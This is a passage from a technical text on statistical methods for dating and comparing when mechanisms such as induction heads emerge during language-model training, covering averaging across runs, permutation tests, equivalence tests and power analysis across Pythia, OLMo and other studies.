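An average over runs can hide sudden jumps. If ten runs each jump from 0 to 1 at a different step, their average climbs in ten small stages. If six of them never jump, the average levels off at 0.4, which could be mistaken for the score of a model that is right 40 percent of the time.

To see how strong the effect is, suppose that each run follows a logistic with slope *k*, and that the logarithms of the midpoints have standard deviation *s*. A logistic curve with slope *k* is the cumulative distribution of a variable with variance π²/(3*k*²), where π is now the number 3.14159. Averaging over runs adds *s*² to that variance. The logistic with the same total variance has the slope

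$$k_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{k^2} + \dfrac{3s^2}{\pi^2}}}$$

With *k* = 20 and *s* = 0.4, the slope of the averaged curve is about 4.4. A single run goes from 10 to 90 percent of its rise over a 1.25-fold increase in steps, while the averaged curve does so over a 2.7-fold increase.

| Slope of each run | Averaged slope, *s* = 0.1 | Averaged slope, *s* = 0.4 | Averaged slope, *s* = 0.8 |
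| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 13.4 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Infinite (a jump) | 18.1 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

At *s* = 0.4, runs with a slope of 20 and runs that jump in a single step give almost the same average. Solving the formula for *k* doesn't recover the individual slopes, because no realistic set of measurements can determine the averaged slope precisely enough. An averaged slope of 4.4 would imply individual slopes of about 18, 4.5 would imply about 37, and 4.6 would be impossible.

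The formula is an approximation that works best when the distribution of log midpoints has a single, roughly symmetrical peak. If the runs form an early and a late group, the average curve has a flat stretch in the middle.

Taking the median over runs at each step distorts the curve less. If the runs differ only in their midpoints and their number is odd, the median curve is exactly the curve of the middle run, including its slope. Van der Wal and colleagues plot medians with the middle half of the runs as a band. However, if fewer than half of the runs succeed, the median curve stays flat and doesn't show the successful ones.

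### Fitting each run before averaging

It is safer to fit a curve to each run first, then summarize the midpoints and slopes separately. To find the typical shape, one can shift the fitted curves to a common midpoint before averaging them. Components also need to be matched across runs, and a head's position in the network can't be used to match it across seeds. Yao and colleagues looked for the head that contributes most to agreement at the end of training and found a different one in each of the ten 410M runs. In six of those runs, the leading head had also changed since step 2,000. Runs can therefore be compared using curves for the best head or the number of qualifying heads, but not for a fixed position such as layer 22, head 11.

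Separate fits become unreliable if some runs have few checkpoints during the rise. A hierarchical model fits all runs together and assumes that their parameters come from a common distribution:

$$\ln t_{50,r} \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, s^2), \qquad \ln k_r \sim \text{Normal}(\kappa, \omega^2)$$

Each run *r* keeps its own midpoint and slope, and the model also estimates the averages μ and κ and the spreads *s* and ω. If the slope is known, the estimate for a run's log midpoint is approximately a weighted average of the run's own fit and μ, and the run's own fit gets the weight

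$$w = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

Suppose that *s* is 0.4, that a typical run's midpoint is step 1,700, and that one run's own fit puts its midpoint at step 1,139. If that fit has a standard error of 9 percent, its estimate gets 95 percent of the weight, and the midpoint moves only to about 1,160. If the standard error is 23 percent, the estimate gets 75 percent of the weight, and the midpoint moves to about 1,260. When a run's separated counts allow any slope, the other runs can supply a plausible one. If no run has a checkpoint during the rise, the slopes will reflect the prior the researcher chose.

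Runs that never succeed have no midpoint, so the model must also include the probability of success from the previous formula. Otherwise it would treat these runs as extremely late and overestimate *s*.

A small number of runs also gives an imprecise estimate of the spread itself. If the log midpoints are normally distributed and ten runs give a standard deviation *s* of 0.4, the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.28 to 0.73. With three runs and the same *s*, the interval is about 0.21 to 2.5.

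## Testing whether larger models acquire a mechanism earlier

Published results differ on whether larger models acquire a mechanism earlier. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads start to form at about the same point in training in models of every size. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found something similar for several kinds of attention head in Pythia. But Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquire capabilities earlier on average. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the studies date different events and cover different model sizes.

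### Thirty-five models and one regression

Aoyama and colleagues used 15 models with 50 million parameters, seven with 125 million and seven with 350 million, all of the GPT-2 type, and six Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion. Each model contributed one date, the first knot of the three-piece fit. They then fitted

$$\ln(\text{step}) = \alpha + \beta \ln B + \gamma \ln C + \theta \ln M$$

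where *B* is the number of sequences in a batch, *C* the number of tokens in a sequence and *M* the number of parameters. If larger models start earlier, θ is negative. Aoyama and colleagues repeated the fit for each of their four scores:

| Score | θ | 95% interval for θ | Best estimate for a model ten times larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix-matching score | −0.003 | −0.130 to 0.125 | 1% earlier |
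| Head's direct contribution to the correct token | −0.007 | −0.137 to 0.123 | 2% earlier |
| Accuracy | −0.015 | −0.188 to 0.157 | 3% earlier |
| Average rank of the correct token | 0.130 | −0.068 to 0.327 | 35% later |

None of the four values differs significantly from zero, so they dropped model size and refitted, which gave

$$\text{step} = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

They also fitted the regression five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the models, and θ for the prefix-matching score stayed between −0.017 and 0.013. That range is much narrower than the confidence interval, but it understates the uncertainty because any two of the five fits share most of their models.

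The regression is better evidence about batch and context than about size. Every model above 350 million parameters is a Pythia model, and all the Pythia models have the largest batch in the data, 1,024 sequences. The estimate for size therefore depends on modelling the effect of batch correctly, and a power law doesn't quite fit that effect. Aoyama and colleagues trained six combinations of batch and context from three seeds each. With a context of 1,024 tokens, going from a batch of 16 to 128 made the onset 3.3 times earlier, and going from 128 to 512 made it only 1.2 times earlier. The formula predicts 2.2 and 1.7. If the effect keeps levelling off up to a batch of 1,024, the Pythia models start later than a power law would predict. In the regression, that delay could appear as an effect of size and could cancel out a real tendency of larger models to start earlier.

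The three-seed check shows that the dates are reproducible. The standard deviation between seeds was 2 to 16 percent of the onset step, and about 10 percent when pooled over the six combinations. But the check varies only batch and context, so it gives little evidence about the effect of model size.

### What happens in the Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues followed four simple tasks through training in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with one run per size. One task, indirect object identification, is the two-person task from the previous section. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In another task, the model has to complete the end date of a war so that it falls after the start date.

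For models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, they also looked for the responsible heads. At each checkpoint they ranked the connections between components by their estimated effect on the task, and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80 percent of the model's performance. They then scored how strongly each head in this circuit behaved like a given type of head, such as an induction head, added up the scores and normalized the total across checkpoints.

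In most model sizes, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Only three Pythia checkpoints fall in that range (steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000), so "similar" dates can still differ by a factor of almost four.

For each task, Tigges and colleagues found a size beyond which larger models learned no faster. On indirect object identification, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task, and the two largest models had learning curves more like that of the 160-million-parameter model. With only one run per size, the slower learning in the two largest models could be due to the random seed. It could also be due to the training recipe, since developers usually lower the peak learning rate for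 larger models.

Baherwani and colleagues report that larger Pythia models learned to continue a numbered list sooner than smaller ones, although all sizes were trained on the same kind of data. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often the training data requires them. Because all Pythia models are trained on the same data, frequency alone would lead them to learn a skill at about the same time, so it can't be the whole explanation, at least for the smaller models.

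### Do the studies measure the same thing?

| Study | Event | Parameters | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Best head's score starts to rise | 50 million to 6.9 billion | One per model in the regression |
| Tigges and colleagues | Visible rise in task performance or in summed head scores | 70 million to 12 billion | One per size |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Correct token becomes the top guess on one prompt | 14 million to 410 million | Ten per size |

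Only Baherwani and colleagues include models with 14 and 31 million parameters, and their largest model has 410 million. Tigges and colleagues also saw larger models learn indirect object identification faster, up to about that size. Both results are consistent with extra parameters speeding up learning only until models reach a certain size.

The kind of task probably matters as well. Among the tasks of Baherwani and colleagues, completing a word that occurred earlier is the closest match to what an induction head does, and even their small models learned it early. The size trend may therefore hold mainly for harder tasks. Whether a study measures a head's score or the model's output explains less, because Aoyama and colleagues found no significant effect of size on accuracy either.

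Larger models might plausibly acquire a mechanism earlier because they have more attention heads. Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks where they knew the right attention pattern, and found that adding heads lowered the final loss. They suggest that each head learns the pattern independently, so with more heads there is a better chance that one of them will learn it. If each head did so independently at the same constant rate, the expected wait for the first success would be inversely proportional to the number of heads. The 50-million-parameter model of Aoyama and colleagues has 16 heads and their 350-million-parameter model has 384, so induction heads should start to form 24 times as early in the larger one. Their 95 percent interval allows a start at most about 22 percent earlier, so this simple version of the idea fails for the onset of induction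 heads.

Model size also combines several variables. On one of the artificial tasks, adding layers slowed or stopped learning, and models with 8 or 12 layers made no progress in 10,000 steps. Larger language models have more heads and more layers, and the two might have opposite effects on learning speed.

### Steps or tokens

For Pythia's batch size and context length, Aoyama and colleagues' formula puts the start near step 390, between the saved checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. If one Pythia model started at step 270 and another at step 500, neither would show a rise at step 256, and the difference would have to be inferred from the scores at step 512 and later. A nearly twofold difference could therefore be hard to see in the Pythia models, which supply all the evidence above 350 million parameters.

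All Pythia models have the same batch size, so they can be compared in either steps or tokens. When batch sizes differ, the choice of unit can change which model appears to acquire a mechanism earlier. This can happen even if size itself has no effect, for example when a small model trains with a batch of 16 sequences and a large one with a batch of 512, both with 1,024 tokens per sequence.

| Batch | Onset by the formula | The same in tokens | Average of three seeds | The same in tokens |
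| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | step 2,800 | 46 million | step 3,210 | 53 million |
| 512 | step 776 | 407 million | step 813 | 426 million |

The formula gives a start for the large model that is 3.6 times earlier in steps and 8.9 times later in tokens. The measured averages are 4.0 and 8.1. A researcher would conclude that larger models learn the mechanism earlier when plotting against steps and later when plotting against tokens, but both differences are effects of batch size.

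The two factors follow from the exponent. A batch 32 times larger divides the onset step by 32^0.37, but each step covers 32 times as many tokens, so the token count at onset is multiplied by 32^0.63. The order reverses because the exponent lies between 0 and 1. The exponent would be 1 if onset depended only on tokens, and 0 if onset depended only on the number of updates.

This probably accounts for some of the spread in published dates for induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues note that earlier studies placed them anywhere from 64 million to 3 billion tokens. (They also report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts, which sounds more impressive than it is. Both numbers contain the factor *B* × *C*, which varies by more than a thousandfold across their models, so the correlation would be high even if the formula predicted steps poorly.)

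The problem arises within public model families too. A training step covers about 2.1 million tokens in OLMo-2 1B and 4.2 million in OLMo-2 7B, so the ratio between the two models' dates changes by a factor of two depending on whether they are measured in steps or tokens. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracks nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and finds that skills emerge at different times in different models. Families differ in data and training recipe as well as batch size, so a comparison across families can't show that model size causes these differences.

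If the batch sizes have to differ, it is best to report the dates in both training steps and tokens, and to claim an order only if it holds in both. Some readers may also want the dates in total computation used. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with 2.8 billion parameters that learns something at the same token count as one with 70 million has used about 40 times as much computation by then.

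### Shuffling the sizes

Suppose that five models of different sizes acquire a mechanism in exact order of size, the largest first. If size had no effect, every order would be equally likely, and this one would occur with probability 1/5! = 1/120. A permutation test uses the same reasoning. The researcher measures how well the acquisition dates follow the predicted order, then repeats the measurement for every possible assignment of the size labels to the runs. The *p*-value is the share of assignments that follow the prediction at least as well as the real one.

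With one run per size, the smallest possible *p*-value for *K* sizes is 1/*K*!:

| Sizes | Perfect order, direction predicted in advance | Perfect order in either direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

With one run at each of three model sizes, a rank test can't reach the usual 0.05 level, however far apart the dates when the mechanism appears. Four sizes can reach it, but only if the researcher predicted the direction before looking at the results. Six sizes leave some room for error, since the one-sided p-value is still 0.028 if two of the 15 pairs are in the wrong order.

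*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) follows four OLMo-2 models on a task of comparing two entities. Early in training, all four rely on shortcuts, first an entity's frequency and then its position. The 32-billion-parameter model switches to the correct method at about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model at about 1 trillion. The models with 7 and 1 billion parameters never switch. No smaller model switches before a larger one, but because the two smallest both fail, 2 of the 24 ways of assigning the outcomes to the models give this same result. The *p*-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.083, which falls just short of significance at the 0.05 level. The paper suggests that the smaller models lack the capacity for the task, which may well be true, but these four runs can't rule out chance.

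The labels must be shuffled among runs, because a run is the smallest unit that is assigned a size independently. In the invented model's second seed, every head switches 50 percent later than in the first. If the two runs had been of different sizes, a test treating their 40 heads as 40 observations would give a *p*-value of about 0.005, even though the whole difference comes from the seed. Shuffling the two runs cannot give a *p*-value below 0.5.

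### Several seeds per size

With several runs per size, the Jonckheere–Terpstra statistic measures how well the dates follow a predicted order. It compares every run with every run of a different size. A pair scores 1 if the larger model was earlier, ½ if the two are tied and 0 if the smaller model was earlier, and *J* is the total. In symbols, with *T*ₐᵢ the date of run *i* at size *a*, and sizes numbered from the smallest,

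$$J = \sum_{a<b}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\mathbf{1}(T_{bj}<T_{ai}) + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}(T_{bj}=T_{ai})\Big]$$

Here are invented dates for three runs at each of three sizes. Each date is the first checkpoint at which the run succeeds.

| Model | First successful checkpoint |
| --- | --- |
| Small | 4,000; 8,000; none by 143,000 |
| Medium | 2,000; 4,000; 8,000 |
| Large | 1,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

The medium runs score 7 out of 9 against the small ones, and the large runs score 8 out of 9 against the medium ones and 9 out of 9 against the small ones. So *J* is 24 out of a possible 27, and shuffled labels would give 13.5 on average. Of the 1,680 ways to label three of the nine runs small, three medium and three large, 16 give a *J* of at least 24, so the *p*-value is 16/1,680, or 0.0095.

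The ties in this example come mostly from the checkpoint grid, which can give the same date to runs that succeeded at different steps. Standard tables for the statistic assume no ties, but shuffling the actual dates accounts for them. If the grid is so coarse that all nine runs share a date, every shuffle gives the same *J* and the *p*-value is 1.

The failed run can be included without a date, because the statistic uses only the order and this run comes after all the others. Dropping it would weaken the evidence, because *J* would be 18 out of 21 and 16 of the 560 possible arrangements score at least that high, giving a *p*-value of 0.029. If another run had stopped at step 5,000 without success, its order relative to a run that succeeded at step 8,000 would be unknown, and that pair could score ½. In that case, the shuffle is valid only if runs of every size were equally likely to stop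 early.

Models of every size should also be measured at the same checkpoints. If a researcher measured the small models every 4,000 steps and the large ones every 1,000, a small model's first successful checkpoint would be later even if both acquired the mechanism at the same step. Discarding the large models' extra checkpoints before computing the dates fixes this.

A trend can be significant even if only some increases in size make the mechanism appear earlier. Suppose that all three small runs acquire it later than the other six, and that the large model is earlier than the medium one in five of nine pairs. Without ties, *J* is 23 and the *p*-value is 0.021, although nothing suggests that the large model acquires the mechanism earlier than the medium one. A significant result for the range from 14 to 410 million parameters would therefore be compatible with the levelling off that Tigges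 and colleagues saw in larger models.

The 50 runs of van der Wal and colleagues are well suited to this test. Ten runs at each of five sizes can be divided in about 5 × 10³¹ ways, too many to try them all, so the size labels have to be shuffled at random. If *b* of *m* random shuffles give a test statistic at least as extreme as the real labels do, the *p*-value is (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1). With 9,999 shuffles it can't be smaller than 0.0001. If runs with the same seed number read their text in the same order at every size, they form matched sets, and the labels should be shuffled only within each set to remove the variation due to text order.

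### Bootstrap support for an order

Another common summary is the share of bootstrap resamples that reproduce an order. The researcher redraws the runs within each size, recomputes each size's average log date, records the order of the sizes, and repeats this several thousand times. If the complete order "largest first, smallest last" appears in 63 percent of the resamples, it has 63 percent support.

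This isn't a *p*-value, because the resamples vary around the observed averages. A *p*-value asks how often such an order would appear if size made no difference, which requires shuffling the sizes. The two can differ wildly when there are few runs:

| Two sizes with no overlap in their dates | Bootstrap support | Smallest one-sided *p*-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 run each | 100% | 0.500 |
| 2 runs each | 100% | 0.167 |
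| 3 runs each | 100% | 0.050 |
| 4 runs each | 100% | 0.014 |

Support is 100 percent in every row because no redraw can produce an overlap that the original runs lack.

With more runs, the complete order can appear in far fewer resamples than the correct order of each neighbouring pair. Suppose there are ten runs at each of five sizes, the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 in the natural log of the step, and each size's average date is 1.19 times that of the next larger size. Each neighbouring pair is then in the right order in about 90 percent of resamples. The complete order requires all four pairs to be right at once, so it appears in only about 63 percent. With three sizes, it would appear in about 80 percent.

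Multiplying the four values of 90 percent gives 66 percent, which is slightly too high because neighbouring pairs share a size. If the second size comes out too early in a resample, it is more likely to be in the wrong order with the first but less likely to be in the wrong order with the third. Errors in neighbouring pairs therefore tend to occur in different resamples, so more resamples contain an error than if the errors were independent. Recording the whole order in each resample is the reliable method.

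A test for trend on the same data would give a *p*-value far below 0.001, because the data are very strong evidence that larger models tend to acquire the mechanism earlier. They are only moderate evidence that no two neighbouring sizes are swapped. A paper should say which of these claims it is making. It also shouldn't pick the best-supported order after seeing the data and then report that support as if it had predicted the order, since some order will always have the most support.

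### "No significant effect" and "no effect"

Aoyama and colleagues conclude from their non-significant coefficients that emergence is independent of model size. A *p*-value of 0.97 for the prefix-matching score doesn't establish that by itself, because a noisy study of a real effect can produce the same *p*-value. The confidence interval of −0.130 to 0.125 is more informative. It means that emergence in a model ten times larger could start anywhere from 26 percent earlier to 33 percent later.

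An equivalence test turns the question round. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, then tests whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. In practice, this means checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within the chosen margin. (It is 90 percent because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level.)

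The standard error of θ is 0.063, and with 31 degrees of freedom the 90 percent interval runs from −0.110 to 0.104.

| Comparison | 90% interval for the ratio of onset steps | Equivalent within a factor of 1.25? | Within 1.5? | Within 2? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model ten times larger | 0.78 to 1.27 | no | yes | yes |
| 6.9 billion against 50 million parameters | 0.58 to 1.67 | no | no | yes |

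So the regression supports the claim that onset changes by less than a factor of two over the whole range of sizes. It doesn't rule out a change of 25 percent or more, even for a tenfold difference in size. For the average rank of the correct token, the estimate is less precise and in the opposite direction, and its ordinary 95 percent interval includes the possibility that a model ten times larger starts 2.1 times later.

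These intervals depend on the regression's assumption that one exponent holds for all model sizes, so they could understate an effect confined to models below 100 million parameters. They also don't allow for systematic differences between the GPT-2 and Pythia models. The margin has to be chosen before seeing the interval, because afterwards it is always possible to pick one wide enough to contain it.

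### How many runs does it take?

Before training anything, a researcher can calculate how many runs per size would detect a difference worth caring about. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the log date between runs of one size, and δ the logarithm of the ratio to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real), each of the two sizes needs about

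$$n \approx \frac{2s^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. With *s* = 0.3, a factor of two (δ = 0.69) takes about 3 runs per size, and a factor of 1.25 (δ = 0.22) takes about 28.

| Standard deviation between runs | To detect a factor of 2 | A factor of 1.5 | A factor of 1.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | fewer than 3 | fewer than 3 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| 1.2 | 47 | 138 | 454 |

The smallest numbers are too low because the formula assumes *s* is known. If the researcher estimates *s* from three runs per size and uses a *t*-test, the power to detect a factor of two is only about 56 percent. Four runs give about 77 percent and five give about 89 percent. For a factor of 1.25, the correction adds only a run or two.

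Which row applies depends heavily on the mechanism. In the three-seed check by Aoyama and colleagues, the onset of induction heads varied by about 10 percent between seeds, which is close to the top row. If that holds at other sizes, a few runs per size would show, to within about 25 percent, whether onset depends on size, provided that the checkpoints are dense enough. The bottom row resembles the ten invented runs of the large model in the previous section, whose dates ranged from step 2,000 to step 90,000. With that much variation, ten seeds per size would usually miss a twofold difference in onset between neighbouring sizes. Baherwani and colleagues similarly warn that the four seeds per training recipe in one of their side experiments limit its statistical power, because the dates vary so much between runs.

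Errors in dating each run add to *s*. Suppose the true spread is 0.3 and the target is a factor of 1.25. If each run's date has a standard error of 9 percent, as with the invented model's five checkpoints, the number of runs needed per size rises from 28 to 31. With a standard error of 23 percent, as on Xu's sparser grid, it rises to 45. Saving a few more checkpoints during the rise would therefore help as much as training 14 more models of each size.

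Showing that two sizes are equivalent takes about as many runs as showing that they differ. If the true difference is zero and *s* is 0.3, about 31 runs per size give an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within a factor of 1.25.

A trend across several sizes is easier to detect than a difference between neighbouring sizes, because every run helps to estimate the same slope. With ten runs at each of the five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters and *s* = 0.3, a regression has 80 percent power to detect a trend in which the mechanism appears 1.26 times earlier for each tenfold increase in size. With *s* = 1.2, it would have to appear 2.5 times earlier. The standard error that Aoyama and colleagues report for their exponent corresponds to a detectable factor of 1.5, so their regression could easily have missed a size effect of 20 or 30 percent.

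## Testing whether one mechanism appears before another

To test whether mechanism A appears before mechanism B, researchers can estimate when each one appears in the same training run. Anything that speeds up or slows down the whole run, such as a lucky seed or a longer warm-up, shifts both times, so its effect largely cancels out when researchers compare them. Comparisons between model sizes lack this advantage because each run has only one size.

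### The difference within a run

For run *r*, the quantity to estimate is the difference between the two log midpoints:

$$d_r = \ln t_{50,B,r} - \ln t_{50,A,r}$$

If *d* is positive, A came first, and *e*^*d* is the ratio of the two dates. Suppose the invented model has a second mechanism B, and five seeds give these midpoints:

| Run | Midpoint of A | Midpoint of B | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
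| 1 | 1,200 | 1,620 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 2,070 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 900 | 1,080 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 3,480 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 1,650 | 1.10 |

The midpoints of A and B cover nearly the same range. If a researcher treats them as coming from ten separate runs, the 95 percent interval for their ratio is 0.69 to 2.24, which includes 1 and so does not establish which appears first. The interval from the within-run differences is 1.08 to 1.43, which is entirely above 1.

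If both log midpoints have standard deviation *s* between runs and their correlation is ρ, the standard deviation of *d* is

$$s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With *s* = 0.4, this is 0.57 if the two dates are uncorrelated and 0.25 if their correlation is 0.8. Pairing therefore helps most when the dates vary a lot between seeds but each seed shifts both mechanisms' dates by a similar amount.

### Resampling items and flipping signs

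With a single run, a paired version of the test-item bootstrap can show whether the order depends on the choice of items. For each draw of items, the researcher computes both scores, refits both curves and subtracts the log midpoints. The differences across draws give a percentile interval for *d*. If a draw of hard items delays both curves, the difference changes little. If each log midpoint has a standard error of 0.09 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of *d* is 0.08, compared with 0.13 if the items were drawn separately for each score.

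Joint draws are only possible when both scores use the same items. If one mechanism is scored on random token sequences and the other on translation prompts, the two sets have to be drawn separately.

With several runs, a researcher can use a sign-flip test to check whether the order could be due to chance. If neither mechanism tends to come first, a difference of +0.3 is as likely as one of −0.3, so the researcher computes the average of *d* for every possible pattern of plus and minus signs. Five runs have 2⁵ = 32 patterns. When all five differences are positive, no other pattern gives an average as large, so the one-sided *p*-value is 1/32, or 0.031. The two-sided value is 1/16, which is above the 0.05 threshold.

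Once a run disagrees, the sizes of the differences affect the *p*-value. If run 5 had shown the opposite order by the same factor of 1.10, the *p*-value would be 2/32. If run 4 had done so instead, by its factor of 1.45, the *p*-value would be 9/32. A run in which both mechanisms rise between the same two checkpoints may only supply a tie. Two such ties would leave three of the five runs with informative signs, and the smallest possible *p*-value would be 1/8. If A appears in a run and B never does, only the size of the difference is unknown, so a test that counts only signs can still use that run.

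The test assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero when neither mechanism tends to appear first. This assumption is doubtful if B occasionally appears extremely late, so counting only the signs is safer in that case too.

### Curves that cross

Even perfectly measured midpoints may not settle the order, because a gradual curve can start earlier and finish later than a steep one. Take A with midpoint 1,200 and slope 4, and B with midpoint 1,500 and slope 2:

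| Share of the rise completed | A | B | Earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 693 | 500 | B |
| 29% | 960 | 960 | tie |
| 50% | 1,200 | 1,500 | A |
| 90% | 2,078 | 4,500 | A |

A paper that dates onsets would report that B precedes A, and a paper that dates midpoints would report the reverse. The general formula for a fraction *p* of the rise is

$$\ln t_{p,B} - \ln t_{p,A} = d + \left(\frac{1}{k_B} - \frac{1}{k_A}\right)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

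The order is the same at every fraction only if the slopes are equal. It is the same everywhere between 10 and 90 percent if |*d*| > |1/*k*_B − 1/*k*_A| ln 9. For slopes of 4 and 2, the midpoints would have to differ by a factor of more than 1.73. A reversal within this range is a real risk when someone compares the best head's score for one mechanism with a count of heads for another, since the count usually rises more gradually.

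### Induction heads and function-vector heads

A 16-fold gap leaves much more room for error. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads. Function-vector heads carry a compact encoding of a task when the prompt contains worked examples of it, such as English words with their French translations. Adding this encoding to the model's hidden state can make the model do the task without useful examples.

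Yin and Steinhardt scored a head by taking its average output on normal prompts, inserting it into prompts with shuffled answers, and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They followed the top 2 percent of heads of each kind, induction and function-vector, through eight checkpoints in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In every model, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000.

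Eight checkpoints would be too few to measure either slope, but they are enough to tell which mechanism came first here. If neighbouring checkpoints are a factor of *g* apart, each mechanism may have appeared up to *g* times earlier than the checkpoint that first shows it. The observed ratio of the dates is 16, so the true ratio is between 16/*g* and 16*g*. Eight log-spaced checkpoints from step 512 to step 143,000 would be a factor of 2.2 apart, which puts the true ratio between about 7 and 36. The order would be in doubt only if *g* reached 16. With the same eight checkpoints, mechanisms that seem to be a factor of 2 apart could have appeared almost together.

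The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Induction scores rise sharply and level off, whereas function-vector scores climb gradually from step 16,000 until training ends. Without an upper plateau, the function-vector curve has no midpoint, so step 16,000 is its onset. The two scores also measure different things. The induction score measures attention to the right token, while a function-vector head scores well only if later layers can already use its output, so some of the delay may come from those layers. In the 70-million-parameter model, function-vector scores were so low that Yin and Steinhardt suspect it is too small to develop such heads, which makes it weak evidence for the order.

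### Seven sizes are not seven experiments

The seven models are different sizes from one family, trained with similar recipes on the same text in the same order, so anything in that text that favoured induction early on would have done so in all seven. They also share a checkpoint grid, so an error from a gap in the grid can repeat in every model. Agreement among all seven is therefore weaker evidence than the one-sided *p*-value of 1/128 it would give if the models were independent. The correction for correlated heads applies to correlated models too. If the differences in the seven models have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only as precise as that of 1.75 independent models.

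The order in which the two kinds of head appear is convincing mainly because a 16-fold gap is far larger than the usual variation between seeds or the spacing between checkpoints. A 1.2-fold gap would be much less convincing, even if it were repeated in seven Pythia sizes. The extra seeds from van der Wal and colleagues would allow a stronger test, since ten runs of one size, each with the training text in a different order, can reach a one-sided *p*-value of 1/1,024 if the same kind of head appears first in all ten.

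Another way to test the order is to change the training method. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studies models that gain layers during training by copying existing ones, and models that pass the text through the same layers repeatedly. Function-vector heads again emerged later than induction heads, although adding layers early in training temporarily disrupted prefix matching.

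### Do models learn tasks in the same order?

Researchers who track many capabilities can compare the full order in which they appear instead of comparing pairs. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* does this with 91 short tasks. Of these, 53 are simple, such as copying a string or naming a country's capital, and 38 are composites, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters. Each model has about 20 checkpoints within its first trillion tokens, and a task counts as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeds 80 percent. The paper reports a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens between checkpoints, but 20 evenly spaced checkpoints over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart.

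Spearman's correlation, the ordinary correlation of the ranks, measures agreement between two models. Over 45 pairs of models it ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. (The number of models given in the text is nine, but the table of correlations includes a tenth, Pythia 2.8B, and ten models make 45 pairs.) Copying came early in every model, followed by simple string operations, and multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning came late. Models from different families, trained on different data, agreed about as well as models from the same family.

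That is a striking degree of agreement, but part of it may come from how the paper ranks tasks that a model never learns. They all get the same date, just after the end of training. Suppose that two models fail on exactly the same tasks and learn the others in completely unrelated orders. If *f* is the share of tasks they never learn, the expected correlation with many tasks is about

$$\frac{3f}{3f + (1-f)^2}$$

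| Share of tasks that neither model learns | Correlation with no agreement about the rest |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0.48 |
| 33% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.86 |

The orders in which two models learn tasks can have a correlation above 0.8 merely because both models fail on the same half of the tasks, which are then tied for last. Difficulty can have a similar effect without ties. If both models learn an easy half before a hard half, but in random order within each half, the correlation is still 0.75. Repeating the calculation with only the tasks that both models learned, and then within groups of similar difficulty, helps check for these effects.

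Some of the results suggest that this matters. OLMo-2 1B agrees better with Pythia 1.4B (0.92), a model of similar size from another family, than with OLMo-2 13B (0.72), which would make sense if small models fail on the same tasks. When the paper dates each task by the first checkpoint that reaches a given fraction of the model's own best accuracy, the average correlation falls to between 0.50 and 0.53. The paper attributes this drop to weak models, which can reach half of a poor best score early without being able to do the task. This is a fair objection to relative thresholds, but an absolute threshold mixes how soon a model improves with how good it ever gets.

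Coarse checkpoints also create ties among the earliest tasks, because every task learned before the first checkpoint gets the same date. Small test sets add noise. Several tasks have only 10 questions, so exceeding 80 percent means getting at least 9 right. A model with a true accuracy of 70 percent has a 15 percent chance of exceeding 80 percent on 10 random questions, compared with about 0.2 percent on 170. Requiring models to exceed the threshold at three checkpoints in a row lowered the average correlation only slightly, to 0.79, so brief lucky crossings can't explain the agreement.

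All 45 correlations have *p*-values below 10⁻⁷, but the null hypothesis is weak. Shuffling the tasks in one model assumes that three-step arithmetic was as likely to appear before string copying as after it. With 91 tasks, a correlation of 0.21 would be significant at the 0.05 level. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the two models' orders are related, but not that the models learn equally difficult tasks in the same order. A more demanding test would shuffle tasks only within a difficulty group. It would also move related composites together, because many of them reuse the same translations and are not independent evidence.

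### Composite tasks and their parts

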